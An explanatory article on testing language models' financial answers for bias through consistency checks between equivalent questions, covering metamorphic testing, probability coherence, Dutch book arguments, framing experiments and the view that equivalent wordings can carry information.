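# Testing language models for financial bias by asking equivalent questions

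## How a consistency check on a financial question works

In a consistency check, a researcher asks a language model related questions and sees whether the answers obey the relation that must hold between them. A language model is a program that takes text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Analysts and investors increasingly ask these models financial questions, such as how good a piece of news is for a company, whether a share price will rise, or whether to make an investment. Researchers use consistency checks to look for irrational or biased behaviour when nobody can yet tell whether the answers are right.

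A typical check gives a model the same news item under two company names, or describes an investment once by its chance of success and once by its chance of failure, and then compares the replies. Some hold that conflicting answers to equivalent questions are irrational, whatever the truth is. Others reply that two questions can look equivalent and still deserve different answers. Some also doubt that consistent answers mean much, because a model can repeat the same mistake under every wording.

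### Testing without an answer key

The prompts are usually short and restrict the form of the answer. In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2024) told models to act as a financial expert and score a news item from −10 (bad for the company) to +10 (good), without explaining the score. Other researchers ask for a probability between 0 and 1, a prediction of whether a share will rise or fall, or a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain.

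The usual way to test such replies is to compare them with known correct answers, which some financial questions have. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) used exam questions for chartered financial analysts, which come with an official key. But most of what an investor wants to know has no known correct answer. A forecast of next quarter's profit can't be checked until the company reports. A headline score of +4 has no official value to compare it with, and good advice depends partly on what the investor wants. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also point out that even when a firm holds correct answers, confidentiality and compliance rules often stop it from sharing them.

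A model can be tested on old questions, whose answers are known, but it may have read those answers during training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that a model's forecasts of companies' capital spending tracked the real figures more closely where the model seemed to have memorised the company and period. A one-standard-deviation rise in the memorisation measure strengthened the link between forecasts and real figures by about 12%. This result only just reached the usual level of statistical significance, but the effect disappeared for periods after the model's training data ended, as expected if memorisation caused it.

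Software engineers faced the same problem before language models existed. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the standard remedy, metamorphic testing, to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. For example, a tester may not know the square of a long number, but the number and its negative must have the same square, so a program that returns different squares for them has a fault. Once the tester has written down a relation like this, they can check it on any number of inputs without labeling any of them.

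Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, carried the method over to questions whose answers people cannot verify. Their definition of a check has two parts: a relation P between questions, and a relation Q that the true answers must satisfy whenever P holds. For two questions x₁ and x₂ and a model f, the model passes if

P(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

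For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team cannot win the tournament otherwise. In general, if one event cannot happen without a second, the first cannot be more likely than the second. When a model's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the check does not identify which. Passing any number of these checks does not prove that the answers are right.

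### The main relations

Six relations account for most of the checks that researchers run on financial questions.

| Relation | Example | What the answers must satisfy | Basis of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Will quarterly profit exceed $100 million?" and "Will the company earn more than $100 million in profit this quarter?" | Same probability | Logical equivalence, if the rewording is faithful |
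| Translation | The same question in Chinese and in English | Same answer | Logical equivalence, if the translation is faithful |
| Complement | Profit will exceed $100 million; profit will not exceed $100 million | Probabilities sum to 1 | Logic |
| Nested events | Profit will exceed $120 million; profit will exceed $100 million | First probability no higher than the second | Logic |
| Gain and loss wording | A 60% chance that an investment pays off; a 40% chance that it does not | Same advice | Equivalent facts, plus a principle about choice |
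| Name swap | One share-buyback announcement under two company names | Same score | A judgement that the name is irrelevant |

Two questions are logically equivalent if they have the same true answer in every possible case. A faithful paraphrase or translation of a question is equivalent to the original. The two questions in a complement pair are not equivalent, because their true answers are opposite. Questions about nested events are not equivalent either, but in both cases logic limits which answers are consistent with each other.

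The check depends on the question being edited faithfully. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using general language tasks rather than financial ones, and examined 937 of the apparent failures by hand. Only about 62% were real failures. In others, the edit had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. Financial wording makes it easy to change the meaning by accident. "Profit" can mean operating profit or net profit, and "will not exceed $100 million" includes exactly $100 million, which "will fall below $100 million" excludes. Researchers therefore screen their pairs. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had another language model reject any pair whose second question was not the negation of the first.

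Checking consistency between gain and loss wording requires a principle beyond logic. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decision scenarios, a quarter of them financial, and stated each probability both as the chance of the good outcome and as the chance of missing it. Two annotators checked that nothing else in a pair differed. The two statements are arithmetically equivalent, but the rules of probability do not determine what advice a model should give. The reason to expect the same advice is description invariance, the principle that a choice or belief should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person receives. A change in answers caused by wording alone is a framing effect.

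The name swap has an even weaker basis in logic. A researcher replaces the company in a news item and leaves the rest unchanged. "Company A will expand its business" and "Company B will expand its business" are claims about different companies, and either could be true without the other. The researcher therefore has to argue that the changed detail does not matter. This argument may be good, but it depends on claims about companies and markets, so a critic can reject it without contradiction. Yang, Ma and Zhang (2023) relied on a similar judgement in *Measuring Consistency in Text-based Financial Forecasting Models*, when they edited transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. They replaced "we" and "our" with the name of the most valuable company in the same sector, and required the model to make the same share-price prediction.

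### A retailer's profit

In a hypothetical example, a retailer is about to report its quarterly profit. A researcher asks a model for the probability that the profit will exceed $100 million, and the model gives 0.65. In a separate conversation, the researcher asks for the probability that the profit will not exceed $100 million, and the model gives 0.50. Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, because "will not exceed" covers a profit of exactly $100 million, a smaller profit and a loss. The two probabilities should therefore sum to 1, but they sum to 1.15.

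The extra 0.15 sets a minimum for the model's total error. Let p be the probability that the evidence supports for a profit above $100 million. The first answer is off by |0.65 − p|, and the second is off by |0.50 − (1 − p)|, which equals |p − 0.50|. For any p, these two errors add up to at least 0.15, so at least one answer is off by 0.075 or more. The check cannot show which answer is wrong, or whether both are. If p is 0.65, only the second answer is wrong, and if p is 0.50, only the first is. If p is 0.30, both are wrong, by 0.35 and 0.20.

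A gap of this size is realistic, at least for small models. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on pairs of complementary claims in a simulation of agents who exchange opinions. The paired answers summed to 1.18 on average over 2,304 agent states. The argument that such answers are irrational starts from the fact that anyone who bought both bets at the model's prices would pay 1.15 for a certain return of 1.

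### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of pairs that disagree. Zhang, Cui and colleagues count the pairs in which the recommendation changes between yes, no and uncertain, and separately count reversals from yes to no. Yang and colleagues instead report the share of pairs that obey the required relation. Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, created more than 125,000 pairs by altering supposedly irrelevant details, such as demographic attributes, in about 17,000 sentences of financial news. Altering a single attribute changed between 0.58% and 6.05% of predictions, depending on the model and the attribute.

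The share of answers that change doesn't show how large the changes are. For numerical scores, researchers can instead use the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Zhou and colleagues compute it over the scores that one news item receives under different company names. If an item scores 4, 4, 7 and 1 under four names, the mean is 4 and the variance is 4.5. Four identical scores would give a variance of 0.

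For probabilities, the natural score is the size of the violation. For a complement pair with answers a and b, this is |a + b − 1|, which is 0.15 in the retailer example. For nested events, it is the amount by which the narrower event's probability exceeds the wider one's, or 0 otherwise. Paleka and colleagues convert every kind of violation into the profit a trader could lock in.

Violations with opposite signs can cancel when averaged. Suppose the answers about a second company sum to 0.85. The two companies' signed violations, +0.15 and −0.15, average to 0, while their absolute violations average 0.15. Imel and Qi therefore take the absolute value within each pair before averaging. The signed average is still useful because it gives the direction of the error. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked 480 complement pairs about sentence meaning and medical research. Jev, a commercial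 model that returns probabilities instead of text, had an average absolute violation of 0.064 and a signed average of +0.054, so most of its error came from giving "yes" too much probability. For Qwen3.8-27B, when they read the probabilities off the first word of the reply, the figures were 0.293 and −0.264, so that model mostly erred by giving "yes" too little.

Scores that depend on a cut-off can miss a violation. Li and colleagues also count the pairs in which both answers fall on the same side of 0.5, since a system that acts on anything above 0.5 would then accept both statements or reject both. This count would exclude the retailer pair, because 0.50 is exactly at the cut-off. So two studies that each report a rate of inconsistency may have measured different things.

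### Why each question gets a fresh conversation

A model's reply depends on all the text in the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If the researcher had asked both retailer questions in one conversation, the model could have subtracted its first answer, 0.65, from 1 and answered 0.35. The check would then have tested whether the model can subtract, rather than whether its separate estimates are consistent.

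Asking a model both questions in one prompt is a poor way to find out whether its forecast depends on the wording, because the answers tend to become more consistent. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports an experiment in which a Gemma model received an event about dice and its complement in a single prompt, with room to reason first, and the violations almost disappeared. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, the share of complement pairs with a violation above 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. The answers in the dice experiment also became more accurate, so asking both questions together may be good practice for someone who wants a forecast.

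Earlier text in a conversation can also make answers differ. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compares replies to the same last message with and without the earlier turns, and estimates that 44.7% of the replies differ materially. Replies with the full conversation scored higher on average, so much of this influence is useful. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) describes a less welcome kind, "self-anchored drift", in which a model's earlier replies cause its final answer to depart from the evidence the user supplied. In either case, a researcher who asks both versions of a question in one conversation cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the earlier text.

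Separate conversations also match how people use these models. One investor asks whether the retailer will beat $100 million and another asks whether it will fail to, and neither sees the other's reply.

Imel and Qi acknowledge that counting the mismatch as a fault requires assuming that the number is meant to describe the retailer, not the sentence in the prompt. The rules of probability govern a single set of beliefs, and two separate conversations give the model two different contexts, so the rules alone do not require the replies to match. The assumption seems fair for a profit forecast, since the investor asked about the retailer. Models also often give different replies when exactly the same prompt is sent again, so part of the 0.15 could be random variation.

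### Agreement and bias

"Consistency" can mean that a model's answers agree, or it can mean bias consistency, where the same bias recurs across equivalent questions. Bias here is a lean in one direction that the relevant facts do not justify. A model can have either kind of consistency without the other. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.50 that the retailer's profit will exceed $100 million, and a researcher asks for that probability in three faithful paraphrases. If the model answers 0.50 each time, its answers agree but show no bias. If it answers 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, its answers differ but are all too high.

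| | Lean towards high profit recurs | No recurring lean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers agree | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Answers disagree | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 |

Both models in the top row pass a paraphrase check, including the one that is too optimistic every time. Both models in the bottom row fail, although the one that answers 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 favours neither outcome. A researcher can sort models into rows from their answers alone, but sorting them into columns requires the correct answer, here 0.50, which is usually unavailable.

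A researcher can detect a lean between two versions of a question without an answer key. If a model consistently scores the same news higher for company A than for company B, the researcher can measure the difference and its direction. The lean is bias only if the difference between the companies doesn't justify it. The retailer pair on its own doesn't reveal a lean. If hundreds of complement pairs about unrelated companies also summed to more than 1, that would be evidence that the model leans towards agreeing with whatever statement the question contains, not towards any company.

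Coherence is how well a set of answers agree with one another and with the rules of logic and probability. Accuracy is how well they match what is true or what later happens. A model that answers 0.50 to every yes-or-no question is useless as a forecaster, but it is perfectly coherent on complement pairs, and Paleka and colleagues note that it would also pass a paraphrase check.

An incoherent model can be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose a second model gives a probability of 0.90 that the retailer's profit will exceed $100 million and 0.10 that it will not, and the profit comes in at $80 million. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. The second model's coherent pair scores 0.81, while the first model's incoherent pair, 0.65 and 0.50, scores about 0.34. One quarter's result could be luck, so a serious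 comparison needs many forecasts.

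## The case that disagreement shows irrationality

If two questions have the same true answer, a reasoner who answers them differently has answered at least one of them wrongly, and an observer can see this without knowing the true answer. People who call such disagreement irrational can still accept that an incoherent model is sometimes more accurate than a coherent one, because their complaint is about the two answers taken together. Older psychology experiments on how wording affects choices support their view, as do philosophers' arguments that inconsistent odds expose a bettor to a guaranteed loss.

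### One problem, two descriptions

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. A second group of 155 read the same outcomes stated as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while under programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it has the same result as A.

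Each group saw only one version, so the experiment did not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at most 22% of people would have picked the certain result in both versions and at most 28% would have picked the gamble in both, so at least half would have switched.

Tversky and Kahneman compared this to walking through mountains. If one of two peaks looks taller from one viewpoint but shorter from another, a traveller knows that one impression is wrong, even if they can't measure either peak. A consistency check uses the same reasoning.

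Tversky and Kahneman later showed both versions to the same people. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they report that many of these respondents wanted to keep the safe choice when they read about lives saved and the risky choice when they read about lives lost, but also wanted their answers to be consistent.

In the 1986 paper's version about money, 126 people imagined being $300 richer, then chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another 128 imagined being $500 richer, then chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Including the starting sum, both groups were choosing between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. In the first group, 72% chose the sure option, compared with 36% in the second. The different starting sums do not seem to explain this, because further questions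 showed that changing initial wealth by $200 had little or no effect on people's choices.

### Why expected utility theory takes invariance for granted

Expected utility theory is the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. It gives each possible outcome x a number u(x), its utility, which measures how much the person values it. The value of an option is the average of these utilities, weighted by their probabilities p:

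EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

If w is the person's present wealth, the sure option in the money problem is worth u(w + 400) and the gamble is worth ½u(w + 300) + ½u(w + 500) in both versions. The theory allows a cautious person's utilities to favour the $400 and a bolder person's to favour the gamble. But it does not allow one person to strictly prefer the $400 under one wording and the gamble under the other, because it assigns utilities to outcomes regardless of how they are described.

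This is why economists rarely listed description invariance among their assumptions. Tversky and Kahneman remark that it is so basic that theorists assume it when they define an option, rather than stating it as a testable axiom. They compare it with two other assumptions behind expected utility. Transitivity requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Cancellation requires people to ignore any state of the world in which their options give the same result. When experiments showed people violating these rules, many theorists dropped cancellation and a few dropped transitivity, but almost all of them kept invariance.

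The two psychologists kept it too, as a standard for how people should choose. They proposed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, which explains why describing an outcome as a loss can push someone towards a gamble. They didn't claim that such choices are rational, and they concluded that no single theory could both describe people's choices and tell people how to choose, because an accurate description has to include framing effects, which a good standard has to forbid.

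### The sure-loss argument

A separate argument, called the Dutch book argument, applies to beliefs. It goes back to a 1926 essay by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to the statistician Bruno de Finetti's work in 1937. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss.

Suppose an agent treats the model's two answers about the retailer, 0.65 and 0.50, as prices. The agent pays 65 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if profit exceeds $100 million, and 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if profit does not.

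| Quarterly profit | First ticket returns | Second ticket returns | Price of both | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $100 million | $1 | $0 | $1.15 | −$0.15 |
| $100 million or less | $0 | $1 | $1.15 | −$0.15 |

The agent loses 15 cents whatever the retailer reports, although each ticket seemed fairly priced according to the agent's own odds. The bookmaker who sold the tickets did not need to know anything about the retailer. If the two probabilities had summed to 0.85, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the agent for 85 cents and collected $1.

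Nested events work in a similar way. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.40 to a profit above $120 million but only 0.30 to a profit above $100 million. The bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on the first event for 40 cents and buys a ticket on the second from it for 30 cents, so the agent is down 10 cents. It can never recover that money, because whenever its ticket pays, the bookmaker's does too. If profit lands between the two figures, only the bookmaker's ticket pays, and the agent owes another dollar.

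The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if an agent's prices violate the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees such a loss. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, argues that the converse is essential, because if agents whose prices obey the rules were open to the same losses, the threat of loss would give nobody a reason to obey them.

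Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he objects that such a person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he considered absurd. His objection applies description invariance to bets. The agent in the example will pay 50 cents for the second ticket. It could instead set aside a dollar and sell the first ticket for 65 cents. That would leave it 35 cents out of pocket, and it would keep the dollar only if profit was $100 million or less. The two transactions have the same payoffs, but the agent values one at 50 cents and the other at 35, and the bookmaker's profit is the 15-cent difference.

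### Objections to the premises

The argument needs three premises in addition to the theorem.

1. Trading: an agent with probability p for an event regards p dollars as a fair price for a $1 ticket on it, whether buying or selling.
2. Package: an agent that accepts each bet separately also accepts them together.
3. Irrationality: an agent that is open to a certain loss is irrational.

Critics of the trading premise point out that a stated probability is not an offer to trade. An agent can refuse to bet, and it may never meet a clever bookmaker. It might even meet a foolish one who buys both tickets for $1.15, giving the agent a certain profit. Hájek answers this last objection by assuming that agents accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. A coherent agent with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 would then also sell the two tickets for $1.15. Incoherence therefore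 exposes an agent to a certain loss without offering any certain profit that a coherent agent would miss.

Both the trading premise and the package premise are harder to defend when the bets are in money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. She might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because if she lost all $4 she would have to walk home. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments (2013)* states the package premise as the rule that an agent that ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. The woman who needs bus fare breaks this rule for a sensible reason. One reply is to keep the stakes small, and another is to measure the payoffs in utility instead of dollars. The problem affects the retailer pair less than most sets of bets, because the two tickets together return exactly $1 and so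 carry no risk.

A subtler objection applies directly to complement pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Hedden with noticing that the trading premise already assumes that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove. Calling 65 cents a fair price for the first ticket assumes that the chance of losing the 65 cents is 1 − 0.65, or 0.35. But this agent gave that outcome a probability of 0.50. If it weights the possible gain of 35 cents by 0.65 and the possible loss of 65 cents by 0.50, it expects to lose about 10 cents and should decline the ticket.

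This weakens the argument as a proof, but it doesn't make the agent look any more rational. If the agent instead multiplies the $1 payout by 0.65 and then subtracts the price, it judges the same ticket exactly fair. Its verdict on a single bet therefore depends on how it calculates the bet's value, which is the dependence on form that Ramsey objected to.

Other critics accept the betting story but deny that anything about belief follows from it. Hájek repeats an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a "Bayesian Thought Police" tortures everyone who violates the rules of probability. Violating them would then be unwise, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with the beliefs.

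Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, replies that the loss is only a symptom of defective beliefs. A degree of belief sanctions certain odds as fair, other things being equal, even in someone who never bets. If anyone can work out in advance that bets at a set of odds must lose, those odds are defective, and so are the beliefs that sanction them. He imagines beings with beliefs but no preferences, and argues that something would still be wrong with one that thought P more likely than "P or Q". This version suits language models better than the original because it doesn't require a model to want money. Christensen does not claim that the argument is conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that odds are fair or unfair only to someone who values the payoffs, so the defect may lie in the beliefs and preferences together.

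A researcher who runs consistency checks can avoid most of this dispute by claiming only that the errors in the two answers about the retailer add up to at least 0.15. This is true even if nobody places a bet.

To show that the error is also irrational, people usually argue that the agent could have found it by reasoning alone, without new evidence about the retailer. This argument is persuasive when the two questions are a statement and its simple negation, but less so when the connection is hard to see. For example, someone who is 50% confident in a mathematical statement that is actually a theorem violates the rules of probability, but may be responding sensibly to their evidence.

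### From investors to language models

This kind of standard is useful in finance because nobody can observe the correct price of a share. If investors change their choices when only the description changes, an economist has evidence of a mistake without knowing that price.

Defenders of the rational model replied that people would choose better with money at stake, that they would learn from experience, or that market competition would correct individuals' errors. Tversky and Kahneman treated these as claims to test. Their best counterexample to the claim about markets was racetrack betting. Prices for bets on which horse will win are efficient, but bettors underestimate the chance that the favourite will finish second or third. The error is large enough for others to profit from it, and it persists even though the bettors are experienced and have their own money at stake.

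Economists call a risk-free profit from inconsistent prices arbitrage, and Hájek notes that it closely resembles a Dutch book. If traders could always exploit inconsistent prices, their trades would eliminate the inconsistencies. Zhou and colleagues describe Nicholas Barberis and Richard Thaler's *A Survey of Behavioral Finance* (2003) as having two halves. One covers cognitive biases, the systematic ways in which investors depart from rational belief and choice. The other covers the limits to arbitrage, which keep traders from removing the effects of those biases from prices.

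Zhou and colleagues applied this framework to language models. They reason that a model can only be as good at financial analysis as it is rational as a market participant, and they sort its possible failures into biases of belief and biases in attitudes to risk. However, they use several of the framework's labels differently. They call it a framing effect when a model's preferences shift after they translate a scenario from Chinese into English, which is quite different from describing a gain as a loss. They also consider a model irrational if it has different expectations about the same event at two companies, although changing the company's name does not produce two descriptions of the same problem.

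Outside finance, *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the disease experiment and treats it as a fault whenever a model changes its decision while the facts stay the same. The researchers reworded moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas, and report that models changed their decisions in 28.6% of cases on average. On three small open models, a rewording that stressed particular values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, while an ordinary paraphrase changed 18% to 22%. A more vivid rewording had no more effect than a paraphrase.

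The largest effect came from the rewording that is hardest to accept as neutral. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A content moderator could reasonably treat those as different posts. Another language model had rated the rewordings highly for keeping the facts, and its ratings broadly agreed with those of human judges. But such ratings are weaker evidence that two texts are equivalent than arithmetic, which shows that if 200 out of 600 people are saved, 400 die.

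### How far the proof reaches

The case is strongest for beliefs about a single event, such as the retailer's profit, where arithmetic alone proves an error. Even here, the person who loses money may not be the one in the textbook argument. Suppose one investor buys the first ticket on the model's advice and another buys the second. If profit exceeds $100 million, the first investor gains 35 cents and the second loses 50. If it does not, the first loses 65 cents and the second gains 50. Neither investor is certain to lose, but together they always lose 15 cents. A bank that used the model for both trades would bear the whole loss.

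Suppose a model recommends an investment when the prompt gives a 60% chance of success, but advises against it when the prompt gives a 40% chance of failure. Neither recommendation is true or false in the way that a claim about profit is, and the right choice may depend on how cautious the investor is. To show that one recommendation is wrong, a critic also has to assume that the investor's aims are the same in both prompts. This seems reasonable, since nothing in the arithmetic suggests that the second prompt comes from a more cautious person.

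The critic also has to rule out a tie between accepting and declining, because a count of changed recommendations treats near-ties and serious mistakes alike. Suppose an investor cares only about average profit and stands to lose $100 if the investment fails. At a 60% chance of success, the investment breaks even when the possible gain is about $66.67. If the gain is $67, accepting is worth 20 cents on average, and a model that wavers between yes and no does almost no harm. If the gain is $200, accepting is worth $80 on average, and a model that says no makes a serious mistake.

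One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments comes close to a sure-loss argument for preferences. They gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the first decision 73% took the sure gain and in the second gambled on the loss, a combination that gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair of choices gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. Only 3% chose it. But when the researchers combined the amounts and offered the two combinations directly to another 86 people, all of them took the better one.

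Once people see the combined results, they agree on which choice is better, however cautious or bold they are, so the argument doesn't rely on a principle that respondents might reject. When the amounts were divided by 50 and one participant in ten played for real money, 60% still chose the worse combination. If a model gave this pattern of advice, a client who followed all of it would end up with a portfolio that no client would choose after seeing the totals.

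The disease problem has no such resolution. Tversky and Kahneman concede that it isn't obvious which of the two preferences people should give up, and that choices lack an objective standard like the true height of a mountain. They also decline to call every reversal irrational, since looking for alternative descriptions takes effort and a person may reasonably act on the first one that comes to mind. They allow that a description can change how an outcome feels. An investor who thinks about total wealth, for example, may suffer less from an occasional loss than one who tracks each trade. The charge of irrationality also depends on the wording carrying no information about the investment, but people often choose their words for a reason.

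## The case that equivalent questions can deserve different answers

An adviser who wants a client to buy an investment will probably mention its 60% chance of profit, not its 40% chance of loss. A client who knows this can infer from the wording what the adviser wants, and may be right to respond differently to the two statements even though each implies the other. This is the main argument against treating every framing effect as irrational. Some critics add that readers often take a plain number as a minimum, so two descriptions that look equivalent to a researcher may not mean the same thing to a reader. Others argue that people with unsettled preferences can reasonably choose differently when the description changes.

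### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, proposed a stricter standard than logical equivalence, called information equivalence. Two statements are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Anything the listener can reasonably infer from the speaker using one instead of the other is information leakage.

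The standard example is a glass of water. McKenzie and Nelson (2003) asked people to imagine someone describing a glass after the water level had changed. As McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) recount in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, those who read "half empty" were more likely to infer that the glass had started full. This inference was sound, because speakers do tend to call a glass half empty when it used to be full.

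Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment on how speakers choose between equivalent descriptions. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black face and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the rarer colour often came up more than once in six rolls. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of the people with one black face reported how often black had come up, compared with 36% of those with five black faces. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

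A listener who cannot see the die can infer from the wording which die was probably rolled. If both dice were equally likely to have produced the tie, hearing "black came up three times out of six" raises the probability that the die has only one black face from 50% to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. Hearing "white came up three times out of six" makes the other die more likely, even though it describes the same tie.

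Another experiment is closer to the decisions investors make. Earlier researchers had found that people gave a research team a larger budget after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie described a team to participants as either brilliant or hopeless, with the same record of successes and failures in both cases, and asked them to report that record to a manager. Participants were more likely to report the successes if the team was described as brilliant. A manager who gives more money to a team after hearing about its successes may therefore be responding to an implicit recommendation.

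Sher and McKenzie argue that the choice between two statements can matter even when each implies the other. They accept that anything that follows from one also follows from the other, but point out that an experimenter cannot put a fact directly into a participant's head. The participant learns that somebody said "30 succeeded", which is a different fact from somebody having said "20 failed".

### An adviser's choice of wording

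The inference follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let "A" and "B" be two equivalent wordings, and let C be some background condition that the listener cares about. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true,

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C),

then hearing "A" makes C more probable than hearing "B" does:

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

Suppose an investment will end in either a profit or a loss, with a 60% chance of profit. Advisers who favour it say "60% chance of profit" 80% of the time and "40% chance of loss" otherwise. Advisers who don't favour it say "60% chance of profit" only 40% of the time. A client who starts with even odds on the adviser's opinion should update as follows:

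P(favours | "60% chance of profit") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

P(favours | "40% chance of loss") = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/4

The adviser's opinion should affect the client's decision only if it reflects something the client can't see, such as the size of the profit. Suppose failure always costs $100, while success brings $100 on investments that advisers favour and $50 on others. With a 60% chance of profit, a favoured investment gains $20 on average and any other loses $10. If the adviser says "60% chance of profit", there is a 2/3 chance that the adviser favours the investment, so the client should value it at 2/3 × $20 − 1/3 × $10 = $10. If the adviser says "40% chance of loss", that chance is only 1/4, so the client should value it at 1/4 × $20 − 3/4 × $10 = −$2.50.

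A client who cares only about average profit should therefore buy after the first wording and decline after the second. This client accepts 60% of the offers, valued at $10 each, and averages $6 across all offers. Obeying description invariance would mean ignoring the wording, valuing every offer at $5 and accepting them all, which would earn the client $1 less per offer.

The inference fails if the adviser tosses a coin to choose the wording. Both kinds of adviser are then equally likely to use each wording, so the client should stay at even odds. The inference also fails if the adviser knows nothing that the client doesn't. The client may still learn the adviser's opinion from the wording, but that opinion adds no information about the payoff, so the investment is worth $5 either way.

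In most framing experiments the researcher assigns the wording at random, so the wording carries no information. McKenzie and colleagues accept this, but point out that habits that mislead people in a laboratory can serve them well outside it. They compare framing effects to a drawing of two tabletops that have the same dimensions on paper, though one looks longer. People misjudge the drawing because they see depth in it, and seeing depth helps them judge real tables correctly. One man who regained his sight after 40 years of blindness didn't experience the illusion, but he also had trouble seeing depth.

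A researcher who sends a language model both versions of a question is in the same position as those experimenters. The researcher's choice of wording carries no information, but the prompt looks like one an investor might have typed. An investor who asks about a 40% chance of failure may be worried, and how cautious investors are affects what advice would suit them. The wording probably reveals nothing about the investment itself, unless the person asking knows more than the prompt contains. The same reasoning could excuse the model whose two probabilities for the retailer's profit sum to 1.15, but only if people who ask the first question tend to have better news about the retailer than people who ask the second.

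### Whether listeners make the inference

A reasonable listener could learn something from the wording, but it takes evidence to show that framing effects arise this way. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 test by Leong and others. One group read that a basketball player had either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and rated him as more valuable in the first case. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read about shots made tended to give the typical player a lower success rate, which made the player described look good by comparison.

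A third group read the full record, 40% made and 60% missed, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. Their ratings of the player differed in much the same way, depending on which wording had produced the estimate, even though none of them saw a one-sided description. So an inference about what is typical is enough to create the effect.

In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew what a typical player achieves and had less need to guess it from the wording. On a question about a medical treatment, the same people were as sensitive to the wording as everyone else. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in the same way why people prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat". They say the first label implies that beef is usually less lean.

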